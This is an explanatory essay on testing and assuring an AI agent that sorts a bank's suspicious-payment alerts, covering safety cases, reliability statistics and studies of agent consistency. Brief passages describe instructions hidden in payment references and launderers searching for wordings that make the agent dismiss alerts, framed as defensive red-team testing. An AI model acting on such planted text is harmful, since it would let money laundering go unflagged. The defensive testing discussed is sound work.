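Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a trained network's behaviour comes from its training data, not from written requirements. The network stores that behaviour in numerical weights that people cannot interpret. If the bank requires the agent never to dismiss an unusual payment to someone whose name partially matches an entry on the sanctions list, nobody can identify the weights that implement the rule. The bank could trace the requirement to a sentence in the prompt, but that would prove only that the model received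 the instruction.

Structural coverage fails for a different reason. In ordinary code, different inputs take different branches, so a branch that no test runs reveals a gap in the tests. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. Testing the agent on the furniture importer's alert alone might therefore give the bank full coverage without showing how the agent would treat the other 1,999 alerts that day.

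Unrequested behaviour is an especially large problem with language models. In conventional assurance, developers are expected to show that anything in the software without a corresponding requirement is harmless. The bank asked for a system that sorts alerts, but the model it bought can also write poetry, translate Finnish and follow instructions hidden in a payment reference. Nobody can list all of these abilities, let alone show that each is harmless.

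### Tracing the data, or trusting the model less

One response is to apply tracing to data and training, which EASA calls learning assurance. The developer records where the data came from, checks its quality and labels, and documents which training run produced which version of the model. The developer then tests the model on separate data to measure how well it handles cases it has not seen. If the model later produces an odd output, engineers can look for a gap or a labelling error in the data, but they may still be unable to explain how the weights produced it.

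Aviation authorities are extending this approach cautiously. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, agreed with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on a way to approve a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes. The company chose a level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The draft industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 covers only levels C and D because its committee could not agree on guidance for more critical levels. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) had planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

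The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on the development process and contains too little about the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data, then show that the deployed system meets them.

That criticism is particularly relevant to a bank that buys its model, because the bank has no access to the vendor's training records. EASA's approach also starts with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its outputs score, and EUROCAE plans a separate report on that for mid-2027. The bank can still trace its own work, from each alert type in the intended use to the test cases that represent it and their results, but it has to judge the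 model itself by its behaviour.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to make safety depend less on the learned part by surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can assure in the usual way. For example, an AI may fly an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. The safety argument then rests on the two conventional systems. Others put more effort into making the model trustworthy through training and testing, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems need both.

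How far this helps depends on whether a simple check can recognise the hazard. A position outside the permitted airspace is easy to detect. At the alert desk, ordinary code can block a dismissal when the sanctions check has returned a match. Fixed rules can't detect suspicious payments in general, which is why the bank needs an agent or analysts to sort the alerts. Such checks can rule out some of the worst misses, but the bank still has to measure how many remain.

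### How much should anyone trust it?

The bank now has to put its reasons together in a safety case. A safety case usually consists of a top claim, the sub-claims that support it, and the evidence for each. Engineers often draw it as a tree, but a table is enough for a short one. The bank's top claim is that the agent, in its approved configuration, is acceptable for the first sorting of payment alerts.

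| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The bank has identified the hazards that matter | Hazard list, and a review by investigators who did not build the agent |
| The agent dismisses at most 1 in 1,000 suspicious alerts | Results on past alerts that its developers have never seen |
| Unjustified escalations and lost alerts stay within set limits | Escalation rates by customer group, and a daily count of alerts in and decisions out |
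| The agent in service is the one the bank tested, and it receives the kinds of alerts the bank tested | Configuration record, change log and monitoring of alert types |

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the argument to be deductive: if the sub-claims are all true, the claim above them must be true. This makes the case demanding, because the top claim needs all of its supports. Without the last row, for instance, excellent test results might come from a version of the model that the vendor has since replaced.

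A reviewer might ask how the bank knew which of its test alerts were suspicious. The bank relied on which payments its analysts had reported, so any suspicious payment they wrongly dismissed is labelled "innocent" in the test set. If analysts catch 95% of suspicious payments and the agent misses all of the other 5%, the agent could meet the criterion in the test while actually missing about 5% of suspicious payments, fifty times the limit.

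The evidence is accurate, but the bank measured the rate of 1 in 1,000 only among payments that analysts had recognised. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between what a test measured and the more useful claim someone wants to draw from it, and they ask for a reason to move from one to the other. After the reviewer's question, the bank no longer has that reason. The second sub-claim and the top claim therefore lose their support, but the other three rows are unaffected.

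Software can track these dependencies. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a system that accepts a high-level claim only after verifying every claim beneath it, and can otherwise block deployment. This would help if someone forgot to rerun a test after a change. It probably wouldn't catch the labelling problem, because the file of test results would be genuine and the score would be above the threshold.

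### Confirmation bias and recorded doubts

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system to pass. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards in assurance. A team that sets out to show that an agent is safe will look for supporting evidence and generally find some. It might report that the agent agreed with the analysts on 98% of alerts, even though an agent that dismissed every alert would score about the same. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask how much a piece of evidence should raise confidence in a claim, and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well.

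They also have the team write its doubts, called defeaters, into the case. A defeater can challenge any claim, piece of evidence or step in the reasoning. Before the case is finished, the team must either refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see how the team dealt with it. Where people disagree about the whole system, someone can write a counter-case arguing that it is unsafe.

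One defeater for the alert agent would be that the test labels leave out suspicious payments that analysts missed. The bank could ask investigators to reassess a random sample of dismissed alerts without seeing the original decisions. If they found several misses, the bank would have to correct its labels and repeat the test. A large sample with no misses would weaken the doubt considerably, but a sample of 100 would weaken it very little because misses are likely to be rare.

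This answers the criticism well but not completely, because a biased team can fill its case with doubts it already knows how to answer. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding independent people with different opinions. At the bank, the counter-case should come from someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch.

There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, note that aviation software has a good safety record but that little is known about whether the standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what that would mean. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) focuses on areas where practitioners see weaknesses or poor practice.

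Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case finished only when nobody can conceive of new information that would change its conclusion. A bank is unlikely to meet that standard with a language model. It will have to accept some doubts, and it should record who accepted each one, why, and what finding would reopen the question.

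## Measuring how often the system is wrong

The bank has set a limit of 1 wrong dismissal in 1,000 suspicious alerts but doesn't yet know whether the agent meets it. To find out, the bank has to run the agent on alerts whose correct decision it already knows and count the mistakes. A lower limit requires more test alerts.

### How many error-free tests are enough

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent wrongly dismisses a randomly chosen suspicious alert. The probability that it makes no mistakes on $n$ such alerts is $(1-p)^n$. An agent that misses 1 in 1,000 would make no mistakes on 100 alerts about 90% of the time, and on 1,000 alerts about 37% of the time. Handling 100 alerts without a mistake is therefore very weak evidence that an agent's miss rate is below 1 in 1,000.

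A common standard is a test that an unacceptable system would pass at most 5% of the time. That gives the number of error-free alerts the bank needs:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The shortcut works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 suspicious alerts with none wrongly dismissed. One alert in 50 is suspicious, so the bank needs about 150,000 labelled alerts, or 75 days of traffic.

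Passing this test gives the bank "95% confidence" that the agent meets the limit. This means that an agent with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass at most one time in 20. It does not mean that this agent has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely the agent was to meet the limit before the test result was known.

The calculation does not require the agent to be deterministic. If the bank runs each alert once, $p$ accounts for randomness in both which alerts arrive and how the model samples its words. Running 30 alerts 100 times each would also produce 3,000 results, but the bank would have tested the agent on only 30 different alerts.

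The agent could probably process 75 days of archived alerts in a day or two, but labelling them would take much longer. If an investigator needed 20 minutes to decide each alert properly, the 150,000 alerts would take 50,000 hours, or about a year's work for 30 people. That would be enough to test only the overall miss rate. To show that the agent meets the limit on each of ten alert types, the bank would need 2,995 suspicious alerts of each type.

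### What one error does to the number

If the agent makes one wrong dismissal in the 2,995 alerts, it may still meet the limit, but the bank needs a longer test to show it. The bank adds the probability of one error to the probability of none and finds the $n$ at which the total falls to 5%. This $n$ is 4,742 suspicious alerts, nearly 60% more.

| Wrong dismissals allowed | Suspicious alerts needed | Days of traffic | Chance that an agent ten times better than the limit passes |
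|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 75 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 119 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 157 | 97% |

The last column is a reason to plan for an error or two from the start. Even an agent that misses 1 in 10,000 would fail the shortest test about a quarter of the time. One that misses 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would fail it 78% of the time.

The bank has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it starts with the shortest test and switches to the second row after seeing an error, an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Extending the test further would raise that probability again.

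Showing that a rate is below a limit still takes much less data than estimating the rate. To estimate a miss rate of about 1 in 1,000 to within 20% either way, the bank would need to see about 96 misses. That would take 96,000 suspicious alerts, or more than six years of traffic.

### Why testing alone cannot certify an airliner

For aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours, $3/p$ is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of testing without a failure. Published figures differ because they were calculated to answer different questions.

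| Testing time | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 115,000 years | A billion hours without failure, which gives even odds of another billion |
| 340,000 years | 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in a billion hours |
| 1.14 million years | The average wait for the first failure if one ten-hour flight in a billion fails |

The last figure comes from *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

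The even odds in the first row come from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For that observer, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

which is one half when $t$ equals $t_0$. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours must therefore already have seen a billion.

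As developers find and fix faults, reliability improves ever more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, and testers then wait longer and longer for the rare ones. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs, on the generous assumption that the early trend would continue, and estimated that finding the last fault that developers had to remove would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

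Combining several systems does not avoid the problem either. Suppose the bank used two different models, each of which missed 1 suspicious alert in 50, and dismissed an alert only if both agreed. If their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would miss 1 in 2,500. But some alerts are harder to judge than others, so an alert missed by one model is more likely than average to be missed by the other. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which independently written programs failed together much more often than unrelated mistakes would imply. The bank would therefore have to test the pair as one system, which would take the same 2,995 alerts.

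The alert desk's limit is a million times looser than aviation's, if one compares an alert with a flight hour. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that where they can, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The bank seems able to quantify the alert desk's reliability, provided it can afford the labels.

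### What self-driving cars have shown since 2016

The best-known use of the $3/p$ calculation outside aviation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

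At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reported that its fleet had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total through March was a little over 220 million, according to Quartz (2026), so at that pace the fleet would have passed RAND's figure in July.

Waymo reports that its rate of crashes causing serious injury or death is 95% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and its rate of crashes causing any injury is 82% lower. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

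Deaths are harder to assess. Waymo considered the fleet's first 170.7 million miles too few for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have caused about two deaths over that distance, with about a 16% chance of causing none. Crashes involving serious injury or death are more common. Human drivers would have had about 38 over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about 3, a difference far too large to be explained by luck.

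RAND's main conclusion was that nobody could drive enough miles to prove these cars safe before letting the public use them. That has held up fairly well, since Waymo collected most of its miles by carrying passengers. The company bases its decision to release each version on a safety case, and later checks that decision against the crash record.

Waymo also combines miles from many software versions, because splitting them would leave too few for each. Safety engineer Phil Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, and every change in the surroundings, could invalidate earlier experience. As Quartz notes, the miles were all driven on city roads that Waymo had mapped in advance, so they are weak evidence about country roads. A bank that added up results from several versions of its agent would face the same objections.

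### Using what the bank already knows

The $3/p$ rule does not use anything the bank knew before the test. Bayesian inference does, by starting from a belief and updating it with evidence, but an optimistic starting belief can largely determine the conclusion. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger by having the assessor commit to one limited belief and assume the worst about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed the approach for cases that rest on an expert's uncertain judgement.

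Suppose earlier evidence makes the bank 80% confident that the agent misses at most 1 suspicious alert in 10,000. The worst case consistent with that belief has only two possibilities. Either the agent misses exactly 1 in 10,000, or it misses just over 1 in 1,000 and narrowly breaks the limit. Any other assumption would make a good agent easier to tell from a bad one. After $n$ alerts without a mistake, the probability that the agent breaks the limit is

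$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.999^n}{0.2 \times 0.999^n + 0.8 \times 0.9999^n}$$

This falls below 5% after 1,731 alerts. The number depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Confidence before the test that the agent misses at most 1 in 10,000 | Error-free suspicious alerts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

The figure in the first row is higher than 2,995 because the bank now wants a 95% probability that this agent is good enough, whereas the earlier test only ensured that a bad agent would rarely pass.

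It is hard to justify 80% or 90%. For conventional software, the confidence comes from examining the design, but nobody can examine a language model's design in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system whose assessors are 95% confident that it contains no faults. If it then runs for $n$ hours without failing, it is likely to run for another $10n$ hours without failing. Someone with no prior knowledge of the system could expect only even odds that it would run for another $n$ hours.

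A good track record helps less than one might expect. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past uses and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After four good versions of the agent, the probability that the fifth is good would therefore be 5/6, or 83%. But to know that each earlier version missed at most 1 in 10,000, the bank would have needed to see it handle about 30,000 suspicious alerts without an error. The fifth version would also have to resemble the other four, and there is no accepted measure of similarity even for ordinary software. For an agent built on a vendor's new model, a sceptical reviewer would probably reject any starting figure high enough to save much testing.

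Starting small can also reduce the initial burden, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type may need to fly a billion hours over its lifetime without catastrophic failure, but the few aircraft flying in the first year may log only 100,000. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing can provide enough evidence for the first year, and that year's experience then supports the next. The first passengers face more uncertainty than later ones, but the estimated risk must be acceptable from the start.

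The bank could begin with a tenth of its alerts, but a wrongly dismissed alert, unlike an aircraft crash, can go unnoticed because it looks exactly like a correctly dismissed one. A month without reported errors counts as evidence of accuracy only if investigators have re-examined the dismissals.

### Independent cases

All these calculations assume that each test alert is a separate piece of evidence. Suspicious payments often arrive in groups, because one launderer may split a large sum into a dozen transfers. If the agent recognises the first, it will probably recognise the rest, so the dozen alerts may provide little more evidence than one.

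Survey statistics has a standard correction for this. When alerts come in groups of $m$, with a correlation of $r$ between results in the same group, a sample of $n$ alerts counts as only $n/(1+(m-1)r)$ independent ones. If the bank's 2,995 alerts came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 1,000. An error-free test would then support a limit of 1 in 333 rather than 1 in 1,000.

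This problem shows up as several errors from the same customer or scheme. A test with no errors can't reveal it, so the bank has to group its alerts by customer, counterparty and scheme beforehand. It can then test one alert from each group, or count groups instead of alerts. It should also start every test with an empty history, because if the agent keeps notes from one alert to the next, an early mistake could affect hundreds of later decisions.

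### Test data like real use

The measured error rate applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is its reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. A vendor's published scores therefore can't replace the bank's own test, because the vendor typically doesn't know where customers will use the model. Bloomfield and Rushby raise this difficulty for foundation models generally.

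Small gaps in the test data can matter a lot. If the bank starts offering instant payments abroad after it has collected its test data, these could soon account for 10% of suspicious alerts. If the agent misses 5% of them, it misses at least 1 in 200 suspicious alerts overall, which is five times the limit, whatever the test result.

The bank can look for such gaps by comparing the test alerts with this week's alerts by type, amount, country, language and length of payment reference. A category that is common in this week's alerts but rare in the test needs more test cases. For the main test, the bank should draw alerts at random from recent traffic, because staff who pick "typical" examples tend to leave out unusual ones.

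The tools also have to match real use. Suppose the bank tests the agent on an alert from last March, but the customer profile shows today's data. The profile may show that the bank closed the account in April after reporting the customer, which gives the agent an answer it wouldn't have with a live alert. An unusually high score on old alerts is one sign of this problem. To prevent it, the bank has to restore each tool's data as it stood when the alert arose.

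### Correct labels

A test for an error rate of 1 in 1,000 needs labels that are wrong much less often than that. If 1% of the 2,995 alerts labelled "suspicious" were innocent, a perfect agent would dismiss about 30 of them, and the bank would count those dismissals as errors and reject the agent.

The opposite mistake, a suspicious payment labelled "innocent", is the doubt already recorded in the safety case.

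Bad labels tend to show up as disagreement between investigators, so the bank can have two investigators decide each case separately, without seeing the agent's answer, and send disagreements to a third. A 5% disagreement rate does not mean that 5% of the final labels are wrong, but the bank cannot justify claiming accuracy to a tenth of a percent without further checks.

The bank should re-examine a random sample of the agent's apparent successes as well as its apparent errors. Re-examining only the apparent errors can only improve the score, because reviewers will clear some of them and never discover a new one. Using a second language model as the judge saves time, but somebody still has to measure its errors against human decisions, and it may well misjudge the same cases the agent gets wrong.

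### Test cases absent from the training data

Contamination occurs when the data used to develop the model includes test cases or information that gives away their answers. The model may then reproduce an answer from that data for a case it could not have worked out. If half of the bank's 2,995 suspicious alerts were contaminated, the bank could use only about 1,500 to judge how the model handles new alerts, and an error-free result would support a limit of about 1 in 500.

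An AI system may have already seen the test cases or their answers, even when the test uses a bank's private alerts instead of a public benchmark. This could happen in at least three ways. The vendor may have trained the model on prompts the bank sent in earlier trials, if the contract allowed it. The bank's own developers may have copied old alerts into the agent's instructions as examples. Or the answer may have become public. If a customer flagged in 2024 was convicted of money laundering in 2025 and newspapers covered the trial, a model trained in 2026 may recognise the name, an advantage it would not have with a customer nobody has caught yet.

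One check is to compare results on alerts from before and after the model's training data ends. A clear drop on the later alerts suggests contamination, though it could also mean that criminals have changed their methods. Another check is to replace names, dates and exact amounts without changing the correct decision. If the agent does worse on the altered versions, it was probably relying on memorized details. Developers can also give the model the first half of a case and see whether it produces the second half word for word. If it does, that is strong evidence of contamination, but a failure proves little, because a model can memorize an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

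The best remedy is to test on alerts that arose after the training data ended. The bank then has to wait 75 days for enough suspicious ones, and still has to trust the vendor about when the training data ended. If the vendor replaces the model in the meantime, the bank may have to start again.

Reusing a test set causes a related problem, even if the model never trains on it. Suppose developers try 20 versions of the prompt, and each produces an agent exactly at the limit, with a 5% chance of passing the test. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. In practice the results would be correlated, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. The bank should therefore save the alerts its developers have never seen for a single final test.

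### No one choosing inputs to cause failure

The formula assumes that alerts are drawn at random, but launderers choose their payments. Suppose one in 1,000 wordings of a payment reference leads the agent to dismiss a suspicious alert. A launderer who tried 1,000 wordings on small payments would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. Having found one, the launderer could use it on every large payment, however low the average miss rate was in the test.

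Once the system is in use, the bank might see a growing number of dismissed alerts with similar wording, or a customer whose small payments vary oddly before a large one goes through. Neither pattern will appear in a test on past alerts if launderers made the payments behind those alerts when they had only human analysts to deceive.

The bank can hire people to attack the agent before criminals do, giving them the same access as a customer. It should report the results separately from the miss rate. If 50 attackers work for a week and find nothing, that is encouraging, but $3/p$ does not apply, because their attempts are not a random sample of what future attackers will try. If they find a wording that works, the bank should treat it as a defect to fix, however rarely it occurs in ordinary traffic.

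## Measuring whether the system repeats itself

Two agents can have the same error rate but fail in different ways. One might miss the same 1 in 1,000 suspicious alerts on every run, while the other has a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing any given suspicious alert. Engineers can find the first agent's blind spot and send those alerts to an analyst. They can't do this for the second agent, because it could miss any alert. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably.

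To tell the two apart, the bank has to run the same stored alert several times with the tools' data frozen.

### Agreement on decisions and on paths

Decision agreement is the share of repeated runs of a case that give its most common final decision. Path agreement is the share that follow its most common sequence of tool calls. If run $r$ of a case ends in decision $d_r$ after path $t_r$, then over $N$ runs

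$$\text{decision agreement} = \frac{\max_y \#\{r : d_r = y\}}{N} \qquad \text{path agreement} = \frac{\max_t \#\{r : t_r = t\}}{N}$$

where # counts the runs that fit the description. Suppose the bank runs the furniture importer's alert five times.

| Run | Tool calls, in order | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sanctions check (registered name), profile, risk score | Investigate |
| 2 | Profile, sanctions check (registered name), risk score | Investigate |
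| 3 | Sanctions check (trading name), profile, risk score | Investigate |
| 4 | Sanctions check (registered name), profile, risk score | Investigate |
| 5 | Sanctions check (registered name), profile | Dismiss |

Four of the five runs end in "investigate", so decision agreement is 80%. Path agreement depends on what counts as the same path.

| What the bank compares | Matching runs | Path agreement |
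|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent used | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80% |
| Tool names in order | 1, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Names in order, with arguments | 1, 4 | 40% |
| Names in order, with arguments and results | 1, 4 | 40% |

Each row adds detail to the one above, so agreement can only fall or stay the same down the table. Adding results makes no difference here because, with frozen data, the same request always gets the same answer. Decisions are outside this order because two runs can make identical calls and still reach different decisions.

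Before comparing runs, the software should put the records into a standard form, so that two requests with the same fields in a different order count as equal. Khatchadourian warns against also discarding fields just to raise the score. A high score can also be uninformative. One model in his experiments never called a tool on the alert-sorting task, so its path agreement was 100%. Agreement also stays at 100% if every record leaves out the same call.

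### How many times to run each case

Some studies report the share of cases on which every run agrees. That figure depends heavily on the number of runs. If an agent gives one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the probability that all $k$ runs agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

The chance that all runs reach the same decision is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. The agent is the same, but more runs give more chances for a difference to appear. Decision agreement changes less in this example, averaging 91% over three runs and 90% over eight. Path agreement can fall much further, because an agent may have dozens of possible paths. If every run took a new one, path agreement would be 33% with three runs and 12.5% with eight. A fair comparison between two agents therefore needs the same number of runs for each.

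The bank would learn very little about a single alert from three runs. In the example above, it would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing both labels. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) calculates the margin of error for measured agreement at 95% confidence, assuming only that the agent's runs are independent. The margin is 78 percentage points for three runs, which is too wide to be useful, and still 30 points for 20 runs. An average over many alerts is much more stable. The bank could run 500 alerts three times each to get the average, then run a few dozen difficult ones 20 times or more.

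Repeated runs matter for accuracy scores too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which describes the same experiment, it takes about 9 runs per task to detect an improvement of 2 points and about 36 to detect 1 point. If the bank changes its prompt and the score rises by a point after a single run, that is almost no evidence that the change helped.

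### Two studies of financial agents

In a paper from January 2026, Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs on two invented tasks with 50 cases each. In one, agents sorted transaction alerts, as at the imaginary bank. In the other, they fixed, escalated or quarantined errors in financial data. Models on local machines ran each case eight times, and models from commercial services ran it three times. The table shows five of the twelve combinations of model and task.

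| Model and task | Runs per case | Cases with the same decision every time | Cases with the same tools in the same order every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 8 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 3 | 82% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 3 | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4, data errors (25 cases) | 3 | 64% | 20% |

Claude Sonnet 4 used the same set of tools in every run of each of the 50 alerts, varying only their order or how many times it called them. On data errors, the set of tools changed in 44% of cases. For example, the model quarantined a record with a negative trade price in all three runs, but called the tool that escalates a case to a person in only one. GPT-OSS did the opposite on three alerts, repeating its sequence of tools but changing its decision.

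The rows with three and eight runs are not directly comparable. GPT-OSS's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 on decisions is probably larger than it looks, because GPT-OSS had more runs in which its decisions could differ. The records support a comparison of tool names only. They also include the default decisions that the harness filled in when it could not read a model's answer, which may have made some models look more or less consistent than they were.

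Khatchadourian fixed the last two problems in new experiments on 23 July 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran the same 100 cases three times. The harness kept all arguments and results, and treated an unreadable decision as invalid.

| Average agreement | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Full path, with arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |
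| Results only | 54.3% | 56.9% |

Even when all three runs reached the same decision, the full path differed in about two thirds of cases. In the last row, Claude Sonnet 5's results agreed more often than its full paths, which suggests that its runs sometimes obtained the same information through different requests.

Khatchadourian dropped 10 of the 200 groups of three runs because one run in each lacked a valid record. That left Claude Sonnet 5 with 44 data-error cases, one below the planned minimum. The dropped cases may have been less repeatable than the rest. Nobody independently checked which decisions were right, so the study measures how much the agents varied but not how much harm the variation did.

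### Case DQ-003: the same tools, different evidence

It matters which level the bank compares. In the July case, one of Claude Sonnet 5's three searches for earlier fixes found nothing, but decision agreement and agreement on tool names were both 100%.

Full-path agreement was 33%. If only the search term had differed, agreement would have been 67%. It was lower because the model also wrote a different reason each time it escalated the case to a person, and an exact comparison counts each new wording as a new path.

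The wording of the reason probably doesn't matter, but the search term might, because the first run made its decision without the history. The 50 earlier cases in that history had also ended in escalation. If they had ended in an automatic fix, the first run would have missed a good reason not to escalate. The equivalent at the alert desk would be a sanctions check that found nothing because the agent searched for a trading name.

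### Which differences to inspect

If the bank ran each day's 2,000 alerts three times and behaviour varied as much as in July, roughly 1,100 alerts would get the same decision by different paths. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take about 46 people a full working day. Even if the bank reran only 200 stored alerts after each change to the agent, it would have about 110 to inspect. Reviewers who mostly see reworded reasons would soon stop reading carefully.

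Sorting the differences by type reduces the work. In Khatchadourian's older records, 122 groups of runs had the same decision but different sequences of tools. In 17 of them only the order changed, in 58 the agent repeated a tool more or fewer times, and in 47 it used a different set of tools. The bank could begin with those 47, though the other differences are not always harmless.

| What changed | Usually harmless | Worth inspecting |
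|---|---|---|
| Order | Profile before sanctions check, or the reverse | A decision before a required check |
| Repetition | A retry after a failed call | A second lookup for a different customer |
| Arguments | Capital letters in a company name | A trading name instead of the registered name |
| Tools | An extra lookup that returns nothing new | No sanctions check |
| Decision | None | Every case |

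Research on older models supports looking at the choice of tools first. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. Where a model's sequence of tools was most stable, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was least stable. Variation in the arguments passed to the tools was not significantly related to correctness, and was often as small as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. This result is an average over office tasks, so a bank can't assume it holds for the name in a sanctions check.

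Software can do some of the sorting. *TraceCompiler* (2026), a system that turns records of agent runs into fixed workflows, compares the arguments of repeated calls. If the arguments change slightly until one call succeeds, it treats the earlier calls as retries. If the arguments differ systematically, as when an agent searches for one song after another, it keeps the calls as separate steps. For free text, *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani and Chong, 2026) tests whether two runs contradict each other, so a reworded reason need not count as a change. That test relies on a language model, which can make mistakes, so account numbers and names still need an exact comparison.

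A bank can also check each run against written rules instead of comparing it with another run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives an example in which two runs of a coding agent produce the same answer, one after searching the files and the other without looking anything up. The paper's software checks rules such as "search before answering" and "everything named in the answer must appear in a tool result". Each rule has a weight, and a run's score is the weighted share of rules it satisfied. The alert desk might require a sanctions check on the registered name before any dismissal. These checks need only one run per alert, so the bank could apply them to all 2,000 alerts every day. Repeated runs are still useful for finding variation that the rules don't cover.

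Disagreement between decisions is also a warning that a case is difficult. Mehta tested four models on 200 questions that required several lookups. For three models, answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy from 74–82% to 87–88%, but left 38–46% of questions unanswered. For the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose by only about one point. Depending on the model, 5.5–10% of questions got a wrong answer even though the model followed much the same path in each run. The bank could send alerts that get different decisions across runs to an analyst, but it would still miss the suspicious payments that the agent dismisses every time.

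### A defect, or the ordinary variation of a competent worker?

Low path agreement could mean that a regulated process is out of control. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use for money-laundering controls, directs examiners to concentrate on a bank's policies, procedures and processes, and to review individual decisions to test them. If the bank's procedure requires a sanctions check and one run in five skips it, the process has failed even if all five decisions are right. Elkoussy and Perez take the same view of a medical agent that skips a required check for dangerous drug combinations or conditions. Rabanser and colleagues add that varied paths make compliance harder to audit.

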